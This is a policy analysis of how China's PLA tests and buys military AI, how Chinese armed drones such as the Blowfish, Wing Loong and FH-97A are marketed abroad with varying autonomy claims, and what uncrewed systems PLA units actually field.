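Most of the complaints about testing that Bresnick collected come from articles published between 2020 and 2022, so most were written before the 2022 regulation took effect or soon after. The regulation may have been a response to the same worries, but even a very good general regulation would leave most of them unresolved. Xu Chenhua complained in 2020 that China lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. Such standards would need to be as detailed as the document on acceptance, specifying, for example, how many images a target-recognition program must classify, in what weather, with which decoys, and how many errors it may make.

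The complaint that testing costs too much may have become harder to answer since then. Officials who want efficient, cheap research could ask developers to cut trials short, or they could decide that early trials save money by catching faults before mass production. The published summary of the 2025 regulations fits either policy.

The PLA may not have finished writing tests for AI by June 2026, since *PLA Daily* was calling that month for tests before deployment. In April 2025, Chinese diplomats had proposed a testing system based on risk levels without citing one at home. If the government already had such a system, it would have had some reason to offer it as a model, unless it was secret. The PLA could have strict trials for missiles and aircraft under the 2022 regulation and still have no agreed way to test a language model installed on a headquarters' computers.

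## What the PLA asks companies to build

The PLA publishes little about its testing rules, but its buyers write requirements whenever they order software or equipment, and some of these documents are public. They are the best open evidence on whether the worries in Chinese journals shape what suppliers have to deliver. CSET researchers have studied a large collection of requests for proposals, which describe what a buyer wants and invite bids, and another of award notices, which name the winner and usually the price. Both collections cover January 2023 to December 2024.

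### Nine thousand requests

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger set of documents, had the model translate them, and reviewed a large subset by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers data labelling and virtual-reality equipment as well as target recognition. They counted documents rather than projects, so one purchase could appear twice, as both a notice that a unit intends to buy and a formal tender.

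The report by Probasco and colleagues covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most drones and robots to later studies. They found no request for a major weapon system. They did not count requests by task, because some documents gave too little detail and others covered several tasks. The requests are no longer online, and the report withholds the individual references because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation of the requests.

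PLA buyers sought software for commanders that would follow world news, predict unrest and help set military objectives. They also wanted a command system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests were for tools to detect, locate and track targets, including submarines from sonar data and satellites from their orbits. Other requests were for cameras to guard bases or tools to make fake videos.

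Some buyers had the same worries as the engineers who write in Chinese journals. One wanted software for the "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel", a version of the problem that troubled Chen Weijun and co-authors. Others wanted help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter, and algorithms to resist enemy jamming. Nothing shows that the articles prompted these requests, but the buyers evidently took the problems seriously. The buyer of the camouflage software was still asking for a capability. Assurance would also require the supplier to prove that the software works on unfamiliar camouflage.

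### How small and how fast

News accounts of the study stress speed and low cost. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, for example, describes "rapid, low-cost experimentation". The summary of *China's Military AI Wish List* says most requests involve small budgets and short timelines, "often three to six months". In the body of the report, however, Probasco and colleagues write only that "many" requests are for small amounts and that "numerous" ones require completion within three to six months of signing. They give no count, average or median for either, so it is safer to say only that many requests are small and many are quick.

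The award notices give firmer figures on money. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices, of which 2,090 include a price. The priced contracts total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, and most are small. McFaul and colleagues also counted more awards over time, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report a 16% rise, but their totals give 20%.

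In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The table covers the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract | Supplier with the most contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), 90 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 |
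| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 |

Companies that report no state ownership make up 243 of the 338 companies and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The state-owned companies won the larger contracts and have supplied the PLA for decades, so they probably know its trials better than a young software firm. Many requests bar companies with less than three years in business, a crude check on the supplier that does not assess the product. The rule has exceptions, since the PLA has sought models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

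The share of requests that led to a contract cannot be calculated from the two collections, because the researchers did not match them document by document and the PLA may have awarded some contracts without publishing a notice.

### What the buyers put in numbers

The most exact accuracy requirements that Probasco and colleagues report are for cameras. Some buyers wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and software that could identify a person photographed at an angle of 60 degrees with up to 97% accuracy. Other buyers wanted face-recognition systems that work on people wearing masks and resist "spoofing", such as an intruder holding up a photograph of someone else. The last two requirements are for robustness, which Chinese engineers complain that military AI lacks.

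Probasco and colleagues do not define the error rate. If it is the chance that the software mistakes one stranger for another, a tester needs about 30 million comparisons without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million. Photographs of about 7,750 people provide that many pairs, because the tester can compare every face with every other. The pairs are not fully independent, but the test takes only an afternoon. Nobody can test a drone's target recognition this way, because each picture of a launcher counts as only one trial.

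Even an error rate of one in 10 million may be too high. Another buyer wanted storage for five million faces. At that error rate, a system that compared each visitor with all five million would produce a false match for about 39% of visitors. The error-rate requirement is useful only if the buyer has worked out how the troops will use the system.

A request for a deepfake detector came closer to including a test in the purchase. The buyer wanted software to recognise fake images and videos of people, including those with a replaced face or head. It asked for four detection models and three benchmark datasets for comparing them. Several models may catch fakes that one would miss. But if one supplier provides both the models and the benchmarks, the buyer would need some secret fakes of its own, just as it would need secret images to test missile seekers.

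The wording is looser for a system closer to combat. One buyer wanted software to support "multi-domain support fire and reconnaissance", over communications with "low response latency, and high reliability". Probasco and colleagues quote no figure for latency or reliability. A link that delivers 99 messages in 100 might count as highly reliable in an office, but an artillery battery would need to know what happens if the undelivered message is an order to cease fire.

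Forecasting software would be even harder to accept or reject. One request was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", including the direction they would take. If such events happen twice a year, a buyer with a three-month contract might not see one before payment was due. The supplier could test the software on past events instead, but a language model's training data may already include their outcomes.

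### Contracts for testing tools

A few of the awards pay for testing. Beijing Jiao Tong University won a contract for an "uncertainty analysis module and verification environment" for deep reinforcement learning. An uncertainty module estimates how reliable the software's decisions are. A drone with a good module might return control to its operator when it encounters a scene unlike any in its training. McFaul and colleagues think the project probably supports work on assessing robustness. The contract is a sign of progress since Xu Chenhua complained about missing standards, though a single module falls far short of a standard.

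Rainbow UAV Technology, which makes the Rainbow series of armed drones, won a contract to develop measures and a model for verifying how well a sensor payload performs on the Rainbow-4. The company knows its own aircraft best, but it also benefits if the measures favour its product. Northwestern Polytechnical University won nearly $700,000 for the "design and verification" of an algorithm, which puts the designer in charge of at least some of the checking. The PLA may repeat these checks with its own testers, but the award notices would not show this.

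Tsinghua University's contract is for software that generates virtual targets for drones, but the purpose of the targets is unclear. McFaul and colleagues suggest that the software could stress-test drones' targeting systems. The Chinese title includes 对抗, which can mean "adversarial" or "countering", so the targets might be opponents for training or decoys to fool an enemy's drones. If Chinese drones face these targets in trials, the contract addresses a concern that the engineers raised repeatedly.

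Probasco and colleagues describe no request that requires human confirmation of the software's recommendations, an explanation of its output, a trial period with troops or a pass mark in an acceptance test. McFaul and colleagues describe no such requirement either, but the award notices they studied contain little more than a title, a winner and a price, so few could reveal one. The requests are longer, so the absence of these requirements there is better evidence that the PLA does not ask for them. That evidence is still weak, because the researchers were looking for capabilities and quote only a small part of what they read. Buyers may also share detailed test conditions only with companies that have registered to bid.

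A simple count would improve on this. McFaul and colleagues, following a method that Probasco and colleagues also adopted, used search terms that include the Chinese for "explainability", "human in the loop", "adversarial training" and "validation set". The researchers could report how many requests, and what share of the targeting requests, contain each term. A low share would need careful interpretation, since buyers can require a test without using any of those words.

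### What a six-month deadline means

A short contract limits how much testing a supplier can do before delivery. Suppose a company has six months to produce a program that recognises launchers, and building it takes four. At ten trials a day, the remaining 60 days allow 600 trials. If the program passes all of them, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 0.5%. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take longer than the whole contract. A contract that runs from April to October also allows no trials in snow.

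Budgets also limit testing. The average contract for a company without state ownership is worth about $170,000. If each trial with a real vehicle cost $500 (a hypothetical figure), 300 trials would cost $150,000, leaving about $20,000 for the software. Either the PLA pays for field trials separately or many of these products reach it after very few trials.

Whether the short deadlines matter depends on how the PLA uses the products. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests are trial purchases or prototypes, and that the PLA has low expectations for each. Several award titles fit this view, such as a Beijing University of Technology contract for a "proof-of-concept prototype" of hardware that helps a swarm navigate. Six months is a sensible deadline for a prototype, because the buyer can learn whether an idea is worth pursuing without spending much and leave the serious trials for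 later. Letting troops try 20 rough prototypes may also involve more testing than perfecting one design on paper.

The explanation does not cover every order. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. These are finished goods, so a short deadline may simply mean that they already exist. Commercial customers may have tested them thoroughly, but not against an enemy trying to fool them. The worst case lies between the two, when a unit keeps a prototype that did well in an exercise. The later trials are then skipped without anyone choosing to skip them, because there is no formal decision to field the prototype.

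The documents can't show how often this happens, because the later stages tend not to be public. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may gain access to work that the PLA awards by invitation or to a single source. Testing before fielding would come at that stage. The public collections therefore overrepresent the period when light testing is normal, and an American who treated them as a sample of how China fields AI would underestimate how much it tests.

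Probasco and colleagues conclude from the deadlines that Washington should reform its buying and experiment faster, but they attach the word "responsible" to the adoption of AI. In *China's AI Arsenal*, their March 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, the same three researchers report approvingly on reforms to speed up American purchasing. They also write that systems must become more reliable, transparent and secure before commanders can trust them. Their argument supports building more prototypes, but not issuing them to troops untested.

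### Software in place of weak officers

In the most debated argument in *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast war would overwhelm it. Software that anticipates an enemy's moves might make up for officers with little combat experience, and they write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to a weak officer corps. American rules, by contrast, require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by trained people. Relying too much on the software could lead the PLA to misread a signal in a crisis.

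PLA buyers plainly want decision-support systems, and the PLA's own phrase "five incapables" shows that it worries about its officers. The claim that it wants the systems to compensate for those officers is an inference, which some passages state more firmly than others. In the summary of *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA views the systems as a means of compensating for weak officers. In the takeaways they write only that it "may be" particularly interested for that reason, and they support the point about distrust of officers with an earlier article by Bresnick, not the procurement requests. The Decoder reports without the hedge that the systems "are meant to compensate".

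Contract prices give some reason to doubt that the PLA is buying replacements for command staff. Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 to develop a "human-machine integrated intelligent decision control system". That sum pays for research but is too small to replace a brigade staff. The comparison with the United States is also uneven, because it sets an American rule on human control against the temptation for Chinese officers to rely too much on software. American officers can do the same, and Chinese diplomats and newspapers also insist on human control.

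Meia Nouwens, in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests another motive, that leaders troubled by corruption among senior officers could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal ones. A disloyal officer may be competent, so software for that purpose would have to limit what he can do, whereas software for a weak officer would advise him. Bresnick writes in an article for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from using decision-support systems well. A battalion commander gains little from fast advice if he has to wait for permission to follow it.

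Lim grants that the procurement evidence is compelling, but finds almost no support in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, for letting AI stand in for commanders. Since the early years of the AI boom, its contributors have repeated that only a person can bear the responsibility of war. They accept delegating limited autonomy as long as commanders can step in. Lim argues that if software is replacing weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this change on an institution that has publicly taken the opposite position, which is one reason to doubt it will succeed. He connects the change to the purges, and cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key military posts have a permanent holder.

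The dates don't fit this last connection well. The requests in the CSET collection end in December 2024, so they cannot be a response to the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026. Xi had also ordered the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017. He may hope that machines will fill the gaps the purges have left, but the PLA was buying the machines before most of the gaps Lim describes existed. It is also hard to infer one leader's intentions from thousands of small purchases.

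The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the *PLA Daily* contributors reserve authority and responsibility for the commander, while Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul are concerned with skill. A weak brigade commander might, for example, receive ranked plans from his software during an exercise and pick the top one 198 times out of 200. He would have made every decision and would answer for all of them, as the contributors require, but the software would have supplied nearly all the judgment. Both arguments could be right about this brigade, so the newspaper's position is less of an obstacle to substitution than Lim suggests.

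Requests for proposals can show that a buyer wanted a decision-support system, when, and sometimes with what features. *PLA Daily* can show what the leadership wants officers to believe about who is in charge. Neither can show how a tired officer treats a system's recommendation. Research also provides only indirect evidence. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that scientists at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College built a "virtual commander" that leads simulated wars but may not leave the laboratory. They modelled it on human commanders, including their weaknesses, which makes it a realistic wargame opponent but poorly suited to correcting those weaknesses in officers.

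The requirements could settle part of the question. A buyer could ask for software that makes a commander enter his own plan before seeing its recommendation, and that logs how long he looked at the recommendation and whether he changed anything. This would cost very little, and inspectors could use the log to see which commanders were still making their own decisions.

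## How Chinese armed drones are sold abroad

PLA purchasing documents seldom show how much autonomy a weapon is allowed, but Chinese manufacturers discuss this freely with foreign customers. The American commission on AI relied on such sales claims when it cited the Blowfish A3, a helicopter drone made by Ziyan of Zhuhai. Sales material can show what a maker promises and what it leaves to the operator, but it rarely includes test results.

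### What a maker may mean by "autonomous"

A drone can fly itself while an operator chooses what to attack. The drone takes off, follows a route, avoids obstacles and lands, and the operator watches the video, finds a target such as a launcher, and fires. Other drones have software that proposes targets, which a person accepts or rejects. A drone that attacks without approval finds and fires at targets itself, so if its software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, it destroys the lorry before anyone can object.

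The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, in the wording Kania quotes, as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A drone that needs a person's approval to attack does not meet this definition. Many products are harder to classify because a person gives an order and the drone does the rest. The person has chosen the target if the order is to hit the vehicle on the screen, but the software chooses it if the order is to attack any launcher in the valley.

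Kania points out that nobody can judge a drone's autonomy from its appearance. A demonstration may not help much either, since the flight looks the same whether the software found the target or an engineer entered its coordinates beforehand. Báo Mới's *Triển lãm Chu Hải 2026* (2026), a Vietnamese preview of that year's Zhuhai airshow, similarly notes that a swarm that keeps formation in a programmed scenario has not shown that it can organise an attack under jamming.

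### Ziyan's Blowfish

Ziyan described how its drones attack to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper (*Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks*, 2019). At the push of a button, up to ten drones take off, form a swarm and fly to a "designated target". When ordered to attack, they engage it "autonomously in a coordinated manner", then fly home and land. By this account, a person picks the target and orders the strike, while the software flies the drones and coordinates the attack. Ziyan did not mention any software that recognises targets.

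Ziyan's advertising for the A3 is vaguer. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) quotes the company as saying that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", which include "fixed-point timing detection", "fixed-range reconnaissance" and "targeted precision strikes". The English is poor, but the two reconnaissance missions seem to involve flying to a set place and observing it. In the strikes, the drone may simply release its weapons over coordinates that someone has entered, but the wording would also fit a drone that picks its own targets.

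The A3's weapons suggest the simpler reading, that it attacks coordinates set by an operator. According to Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019), the A3 weighs 38 kg and can carry eight mortar shells or grenades, which it drops from at least 300 metres. A shell takes about eight seconds to fall that far, and in that time a lorry doing 40 km/h travels nearly 90 metres. Unless the shells are guided, they are useful only against stationary targets, for which an operator's coordinates work as well as target recognition. The A3 can also carry a machine gun, which would demand much more of the software or the operator.

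Army Recognition reports that the drones in a Blowfish swarm keep formation by communicating directly with each other, so they can avoid collisions even without a signal from the ground station. This makes the swarm more robust to jamming but may make it harder to control. If jamming starts a minute after the order to attack, and a bus then stops beside the target, the operator cannot call the drones off. They would turn back only if Ziyan had programmed them to do so on losing contact.

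Descriptions of the Blowfish family have varied by year and audience. When Ziyan showed a model with dummy mortar grenades at a 2018 arms fair in France, Army Recognition (2018) called it "remotely-controlled". Ball (2020) described a Ziyan data link through which several ground stations can control and monitor a drone. The link supports up to ten aircraft, the same number as the swarm, which suggests that Ziyan expected people on the ground to stay involved. Unmanned Systems Technology lists a later model, the Blowfish A4, for reconnaissance, mapping and cargo.

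There is little evidence of sales. Air Recognition wrote in 2019 that Emirati forces were deploying a military version of the A3. Defense One cited a paper by Gregory Allen, then an official at the Pentagon's AI centre, according to which Ziyan was negotiating to sell the older A2 to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Neither source gives a quantity or mentions a contract.

### What Esper claimed

The best-known American statement about these exports came from Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, on 5 November 2019. According to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East, and that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal strikes. He did not name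 a product or say who was buying the advertised drones. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that he stressed the word "advertised".

Others soon dropped the qualification and merged the two statements. FlightGlobal reported that China was exporting drones to the Middle East that "are capable of launching autonomous attacks". Defense One wrote in a headline that China was exporting "killer robots" there. Kania, who thinks Esper may have had Ziyan in mind, keeps the word "advertised" but also merges the two statements. The combined version may be true, since the Emirates are in the Middle East, but the support for it is one sentence in a trade magazine.

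A later Department of Defense text describes Chinese makers as selling "autonomous drones they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes". This wording now presents the autonomy as a fact and the strikes as only a claim, which is backwards. A helicopter that drops mortar shells can obviously kill people, but it is doubtful how much of the attack it carries out without a person.

Esper's original wording was careful, and the product literature partly supports it. Ziyan advertised that the A3 could strike autonomously, but "full autonomy" goes further than the phrases Defense One quoted, and in Ziyan's own account of a swarm attack the drones wait for an order. While answering questions after the speech, Esper also said he hoped AI in American tanks would tell a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds and turn the gun, leaving a "man in the loop" to decide whether to fire.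 That is more automated target recognition than Ziyan described in either text.

### Wing Loong and Rainbow drones

The armed drones that China exports in large numbers are bigger and simpler to classify. They belong mainly to two families of propeller aircraft, the Wing Loong, made by the state aviation group AVIC, and the Rainbow or CH series, made by the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC). *The Sky's the Limit* (Madhavan, 2025) uses SIPRI's arms-transfer data to estimate orders by country. The estimates add up to about 415 aircraft for 17 countries, with two-thirds going to Pakistan (103), Saudi Arabia (85), the United Arab Emirates (50) and Egypt (42). Ethiopia has also used Chinese drones, but no figure is available. Madhavan counted only fixed-wing drones, so any Blowfish sales would be missing.

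People fly these drones from the ground, and the Wing Loong connects to its ground station by satellite. Kania reports that the designer of the GJ-1, the PLA's version of the Wing Loong, called it "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself in unexpected conditions. The claim does not extend to finding or attacking targets. Kania adds that makers could modify some large Chinese drones to operate with more autonomy. A software update could therefore make a Wing Loong more autonomous without any change an inspector could see from outside.

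Madhavan's explanations for the sales have little to do with autonomy, and an armed, remotely piloted aircraft was enough for these customers. Chinese drones cost a fraction as much as Western ones and usually stay in the air longer, even if they are slower or carry less. Armed models were also available from China, whereas the United States modified the Predator drones it sold to the Emirates so that they could not carry weapons, and the Emirates turned to the Wing Loong.

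### What the state makers now offer

The state arms companies are also promoting more automated systems. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, Norinco played a video about its Intelligent Precision Strike System. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025), the system sends out drones, tracks what they find, draws up strike plans and distributes firing data. In the video, it did nearly all of this autonomously but did not give the command to fire. The PLA has used the system in an exercise.

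Norinco's system proposes targets and divides the work as Esper's imagined tank would. It falls well short of the future that Norinco executive Zeng Yi forecast in 2018, with no people fighting on battlefields, perhaps as early as 2025.

CASC's FH-97A, a jet drone meant to accompany crewed stealth fighters, is harder to classify. CASC brought a full-size aircraft to Zhuhai in December 2026 after showing only models at earlier airshows, and *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) points to images of it in flight tests. CASC says that after human authorisation the drone autonomously completes the whole sequence of reconnaissance, control, strike and damage assessment. *FH-97A真機珠海航展首度曝光* (HK01, 2026), a Hong Kong report, describes a sequence in which the drone searches ahead and sends back what it sees, a fighter pilot authorises it to fire, and the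 drone then locks on, launches and checks the result.

According to HK01, the pilot approves a particular target. But CASC's phrase puts reconnaissance after authorisation, so the pilot might approve a patrol before the drone had found anything. The drone would then select its own targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The word order in a brochure is not enough to establish which reading is correct. A buyer would need to see what the pilot's screen shows at the moment of approval.

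CASC also sells the software that links such aircraft. Its Hongshan system coordinates drones, ground vehicles and boats and produces "AI-generated strike plans", according to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026). For the airshow, CASC planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 km away. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that systems at the remote end need to make decisions autonomously to make up for satellite delay.

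Song's point about satellite delay is a good reason to automate the drones' flying but a poor one to automate the decision to fire. A command and reply through a geostationary satellite take about half a second. In that time a Blowfish A2 flies 18 metres at its top speed, which Global Times gives as 130 km/h. Ten of them steered from Zhuhai could easily collide, so they must avoid one another without help. But an officer needs several seconds to look at a picture and decide whether it shows a launcher, so another half second hardly matters.

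| Product | What the machine does, in the maker's account | What a person does | Known users | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowfish swarm | Flies, keeps formation, carries out the attack | Designates the target and orders the attack | Emirati forces, in one report | Flies itself, attacks on order |
| Wing Loong and CH | Lands itself if conditions change (claimed for the GJ-1) | Flies the drone remotely and controls its weapons | About 18 countries | Partly flies itself |
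| Norinco strike system | Tracks targets and plans strikes | Gives the command to fire | PLA, in an exercise | Proposes targets |
| FH-97A | Finds, attacks and assesses after authorisation | Authorises, at a point the maker leaves unclear | In flight tests | Attacks on order, or possibly without approval of each target |

Norinco's video and CASC's claims describe functions but not how well they work. CASC says Hongshan offers "effective control and traceability" and is comparable to foreign systems, but Liang reports no trial results to support this. Liang also writes that the system will accept new algorithms quickly and refine its coordination with data from confrontations. Each change could make earlier trials out of date, including any a customer ran on delivery.

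### Crashes and repeat orders

Kania notes that Chinese armed drones have sometimes performed badly and that some have crashed, but gives no numbers. Crash counts would also have to be compared with flying hours to show how reliable the drones are. Losing five of Egypt's 42 drones in a month would be a disaster, but losing five over ten years of heavy use might be tolerable.

Crashes also provide little evidence about AI. A failed engine or a lost satellite link can bring down a remotely piloted aircraft that uses no machine learning. A fault in automatic landing would be a software failure, but not an error in target recognition. A drone that misidentifies a lorry as a launcher can fly home undamaged, so the error would not appear in accident records. To measure such errors, investigators would have to compare what the drone identified with what was actually there.

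Repeat orders are weak evidence that customers find Chinese armed drones reliable enough for the price. According to Madhavan, Pakistan ordered 50 armed drones in 2011 and later placed two more sizeable orders. The Emirates bought the Wing Loong and later the Wing Loong II. Saudi Arabia placed a very large order in 2017 and ordered the newer Wing Loong 10B in 2024. Pakistan has political reasons to buy Chinese weapons, but Saudi Arabia and the Emirates buy relatively few Chinese arms apart from drones and missiles, so their orders are better evidence of how customers judge the drones.

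Foreign wars may also provide some of the testing that the PLA cannot do. Saudi Arabia has used Chinese drones in Yemen, Egypt has used them in Sinai, and Ethiopia has used them against Tigrayan forces. Kania and Madhavan both think that exports give Chinese makers information about how their drones perform. But like American data from recent wars, this information would come from fighting much weaker opponents, and the makers would learn only what their customers chose to share.

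### What the export controls restrict

China's Ministry of Commerce regulates exports of military and dual-use technology, including armed drones. In July 2024, Madhavan writes, it changed the controls to prohibit exports of civilian drones for military use. Under that rule, the legality of a sale depends on the customer's purpose, whether the drone picks out vehicles by itself or an operator flies it by hand.

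Madhavan describes no condition tied to autonomy for either civilian or armed drones. Licensing officials could still attach private terms to a particular sale. But the conditions that have visibly affected the armed drone market were American restrictions on which countries could buy and whether the aircraft could carry weapons. Kania writes that Chinese companies have been less constrained in selling to militaries that American companies could not or would not supply.

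The rule on intended use is also hard to enforce. Ziyan's fire-control unit can connect a drone to either weapons or cargo equipment, Ball reports, so a customer could buy a cargo helicopter and arm it later. The consumer drone maker DJI opposes military use of its products, but Ukrainian forces convert its Mavic drones for combat. A customer can also add target-recognition software to an unarmed drone, and the exporter may never find out.

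### Sales talk, export versions and loose rules

Ziyan probably exaggerated the Blowfish's autonomy. It had a strong incentive to make its drone sound more independent than its rivals' drones, and its own account of an attack describes less autonomy than its advertising does. The Blowfish is therefore weaker evidence that China exports under-tested autonomous weapons, because the drone may have little autonomy to test. Ziyan may still have been careless, since overstating what a weapon can do may encourage customers to trust it too much.

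Export versions may also differ from the PLA's equipment. Saudi Arabia's Wing Loong 10B is an export variant, and the Emirates' Predators show how much a government can remove from a drone before selling it. The PLA's drones could be more autonomous than the exports if Beijing doesn't sell its best software abroad, or less autonomous if PLA commanders want tighter control than foreign customers do. Brochures cannot show which is true, so the American commission could not safely infer the PLA's standards from a product aimed at foreign armies.

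The remaining explanation is that exporters do not have to share the caution of Chinese officials and military authors. In October 2019, a few months after Ziyan advertised its swarm, Chinese delegates told the UN that a binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons was necessary. The export controls that Madhavan describes do not restrict sales on those grounds. But China defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that none of these products would clearly qualify, and their makers could sell them without defying their government.

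The caution in Chinese military writings would not have stopped these sales either. The *PLA Daily*'s December 2024 formula, that humans plan and AI executes, closely matches what CASC now offers with the FH-97A. Among the newspaper's recent warnings, the June 2026 demand for tests before deployment would require more of an exporter. It concerned language models in headquarters, but a foreign air force could apply the idea by asking CASC for the FH-97A's error rate on decoys and making payment depend on the answer.

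## What the PLA fields and how its troops use it

The PLA publishes less about its own equipment than exporters do about the drones they sell, and most of what outsiders know about its uncrewed and AI-enabled systems comes from state television and military newspapers. In March 2026 the spokesman for the military delegation to the national legislature for the first time named intelligentization as a priority for defence spending. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert, told Global Times that mechanization was basically complete and informatization well advanced, but that intelligentization had only just begun.

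### Displays, trials and issue to units

The table sorts the main systems by the strongest public evidence for each. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, and a televised demonstration shows that it worked at least once, in conditions its owners chose. A trial shows that someone is testing it. A system is in service only when units have it and train their crews on it. News reports often fail to distinguish between these cases.

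| System | Strongest public evidence | What people do, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended jamming stations | In use by a navy brigade, September 2026 | Operators control them from kilometres away |
| Armed robot "wolves" | Landing drills, August 2026 | Operators steer them from the rear |
| GJ-11 stealth drone | Flights with crewed aircraft, November 2025 | Not reported |
| Mine-clearing vehicles | Trial by an army brigade, April 2026 | Officers operate them |
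| Atlas drone swarm | Television demonstration, March 2026 | One operator for 96 drones |
| University drone swarm | Research test, January 2026 | One soldier for more than 200 drones |
| Humanoid robots | Research tests | Operators control the demonstrations |

The parade of 3 September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats, and state media advertised the parade's "high degree of intelligentization". According to Wang and colleagues, People's Daily used that phrase to refer to uncrewed combat systems, simulation to rehearse the parade, and AI to register and monitor equipment, the last two of which are not combat uses.

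In April 2026, state television broadcast a survey of new equipment, which HK01 summarized. It included drones carrying rifles and the VU-T10, an uncrewed armoured vehicle with a 30 mm cannon. The vehicle can supposedly navigate and recognise enemies by itself under heavy jamming. The only equipment that HK01 clearly places with a unit is the electric all-terrain scooters and other new gear that a brigade of the 83rd Group Army had received.

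China Military Online's official video *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat, and its *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows troops exercising with robot dogs and small drones. Neither caption identifies the unit or whether a soldier or the software picked the target.

The boldest claims are about drone swarms. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that state television first showed the whole process of the Atlas swarm on 25 March 2026, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. HK01 adds that the launch vehicle releases a drone every three seconds and that the drones recognise their targets themselves. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* describes a separate swarm belonging to the National University of Defense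 Technology. Its drones divide up scouting, jamming, acting as decoys and attacking.

The more drones each operator controls, the less closely they can supervise each one. Atlas needs just under five minutes to launch 96 drones. If the operator spent ten seconds checking each drone's target, the checks would take 16 minutes for 96 drones and 33 minutes for 200. If only 20 of the 96 carried warheads, the operator could check the armed drones' targets in a little over three minutes. If more were armed, the operator would probably approve an area or a mission and leave the individual targets to the software. Chinese television has not explained how operators approve targets.

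The chain of command could slow this further. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that *PLA Daily* writers argue that drone war moves too fast for that chain, and cite Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide for themselves. If they are right, the PLA has a reason to keep its swarms under tight control, but it also has a reason to set their targets in software beforehand, since that too keeps the decision away from officers in the field.

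It is harder to tell which decision-support software the PLA has fielded, because software can't be photographed the way a vehicle can. Norinco's strike-planning system has appeared in a PLA exercise, but Sun wrote in 2026 that large models for command had not yet made a substantive breakthrough. Xi created the Information Support Force in April 2024 to run the PLA's network information system. Since June 2025 the force has had its own engineering university, which teaches subjects such as big data and intelligent vision. The force and its university show investment in the network and personnel, but they don't show which decision-support tools brigade commanders use.

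The best-documented case of routine use involves little or no AI. In September 2026 PLA Daily described a navy brigade in the Eastern Theater Command whose jamming stations, spread through mountain forest, once needed crews around the clock. Operators now run them from a command post several kilometres away. The brigade had to deal with mismatched interfaces on old equipment, soldiers whose skills had not kept up, and the risk that the link would fail. For the link it chose fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam but can destroy. In one exercise the directors declared the main cable destroyed, and the operators switched to a backup. The brigade says its troops now handle emergencies in nearly half the time, but it does not say how long they took before.

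### From first showing to unit use

The GJ-11, a stealth attack drone, first appeared in public at the National Day parade in October 2019. According to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to pilot training*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, air force units were testing tactics for crewed and uncrewed aircraft together by 2024, and in November 2025 the air force released its first video of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. The formation flight doesn't prove that an operational brigade has the drone.

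The six-year delay does not look like haste, but it is weak evidence of strict testing, because engineers may have needed the time to make the aircraft work.

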